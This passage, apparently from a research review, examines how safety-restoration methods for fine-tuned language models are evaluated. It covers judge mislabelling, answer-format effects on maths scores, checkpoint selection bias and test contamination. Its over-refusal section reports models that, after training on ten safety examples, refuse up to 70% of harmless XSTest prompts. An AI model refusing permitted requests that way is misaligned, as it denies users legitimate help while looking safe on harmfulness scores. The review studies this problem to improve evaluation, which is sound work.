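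Removing part of an update probably didn't make the Qwen models better at maths, even though their scores rose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that small differences in answer format may have lowered some accuracy scores, so the repair may have raised scores by making more answers readable. The aligned Llama-8B scored 45.9 on GSM8K in their tests, while Zhang and colleagues got 76.7 for the aligned Llama-3.1-8B in their study of one-example repair. Answer format or other test conditions must explain much of that gap.

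### When the safety judge is wrong

Some of the harmful scores are also misleading, because Llama Guard labelled many one-letter and one-word answers unsafe. For the Qwen-4B model trained on multiple-choice science questions, the harmful score rose from 27.0 to 48.7, and Safe LoRA then reduced it to 4.5. Part of that reduction may only reflect a return to ordinary sentences, because Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent.

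Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking the perplexity of a model's answers, which measures how surprising the text is to another language model. In their tests, harmfulness scores tended to rise with perplexity. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format the model was trained to use.

Safety tests can also score nonsensical answers as safe, as happened in Tan and colleagues' tests of Q-realign. Reading a sample of the answers would reveal both errors.

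Results can also depend on which harmful requests researchers use and how they define safety. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much safer than the aligned model on one collection of requests and less safe on another. A second judge, trained to decide whether a model had complied with a request, often counted more failures than Llama Guard, because an answer can engage with a harmful question without giving harmful help. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges' safety scores sometimes moved in opposite directions with further training.

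The R1-ACT results from the DGR experiments show a similar conflict. On three sets of harmful requests, 98.4% of the restored model's answers were safe, according to Llama Guard and the researchers' manual checks. On BeaverTails, a different moderation model classified 40.0% of the restored model's answers as harmful. Both the requests and the judges differed. R1-ACT trains a model to leave its answer to a harmful request empty, so if the BeaverTails judge mislabels empty answers as harmful, much of that 40% could be an error.

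### What over-refusal does to both scores

A model that refuses too readily scores better on harmfulness and worse on maths. On a graph of safety against maths, this looks the same as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, even if the model can still do the maths.

The DGR team's tests with ten examples show that a low harmful score can be misleading. The table combines their results for s1.1-7B on harmful requests and on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded to look dangerous.

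| Training | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 99.5 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 89.3 | 48.2 | 41.1 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 98.4 | 50.8 | 47.6 |
| STAR-1, 10 examples | 98.2 | 69.8 | 28.4 |
| R1-ACT, 959 examples | 98.4 | 18.8 | 79.6 |
| R1-ACT, 10 examples | 88.4 | 56.2 | 32.2 |

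Ten STAR-1 examples made the model almost as safe as 1,000 did, but it then refused 70% of the harmless prompts. The last column is a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. By that measure, ten examples from STAR-1 or R1-ACT made the model worse, because it had mostly learned to refuse. The full R1-ACT set did much better, probably because it includes harmless requests, which the ten-example sample lacked. Claims that a handful of examples can restore safety therefore need an over-refusal test as well as a maths test.

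Refusals could explain some of the maths losses, but probably not the largest ones. After training on the raw DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B fell from 81.4 to 10.2 on MATH500. Refusals alone would explain this drop only if the model refused 87% of the problems. It refused only half of the XSTest prompts, which are designed to look dangerous and so should draw more refusals than maths problems.

A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to someone who wants a maths problem solved. The difference matters to the developer, because adding harmless examples to the safety data can reduce refusals but may not restore a lost skill. Papers should therefore report how many maths problems the model refused, left unfinished or answered in an unreadable form, and its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy would overstate the ability of a model that skips the hardest problems.

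### Comparing whole curves

Most repairs have a setting that controls their strength, such as $\gamma$ in RESTA, the threshold in Safe LoRA or the number of training passes. Testing several settings gives a curve of task performance against safety. One method is clearly better than another if it performs better at every level of safety. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how safe the model needs to be. Suppose method A keeps 95% of the gain at a harmful score of 10 but only 60% at a score of 3, while method B keeps 85% and 80%. If a paper compared them at only one of these scores, the method that looked better would depend on which score it used.

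Wu and colleagues plotted such curves for IRR and RESTA. They also averaged IRR's results on the fully fine-tuned maths model over ten settings, which removed from 10% to 100% of the conflicting entries. Average GSM8K accuracy was between 42.0 and 42.4, depending on how much task data they used for the final adjustment, compared with 43.06 before the repair. On average, at least 99.1% of answers to harmful requests were safe. IRR's small loss in accuracy therefore didn't depend on choosing a favourable setting, so it is much more convincing than a single score.

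Curves can also exaggerate performance if researchers keep only the best points. Suppose ten saved versions of a model are equally good at AIME, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be almost ten points too high on average. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the best combinations from ten passes of LoRA training, but they averaged eight answers per question, which would reduce this overestimate to between three and four points. Researchers could avoid it by choosing the settings on one set of problems and reporting scores on another.

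Repeated sampling has limits. If a model answers each problem $K$ times, the standard error of its average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{N}}$$

Here $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variation in difficulty between questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the first. On MATH500, Wang found that the choice of questions usually contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a comparison as the variation between answers did, so averaging over more answers helps a great deal. It doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, though. The DGR team's two runs on 600 raw DirectRefusal examples differed by 12.6 points, so researchers need to repeat the repair as well as the test.

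Newer problems are useful because a model may have seen old ones during training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several models trained by reinforcement learning improved much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. If a fine-tuned model's gain comes partly from familiarity with the test, a repair could remove that familiarity and appear to damage reasoning. Researchers could avoid this by using problems written after the model's training data was collected, and combining several recent contests would also give them more than 30 questions.
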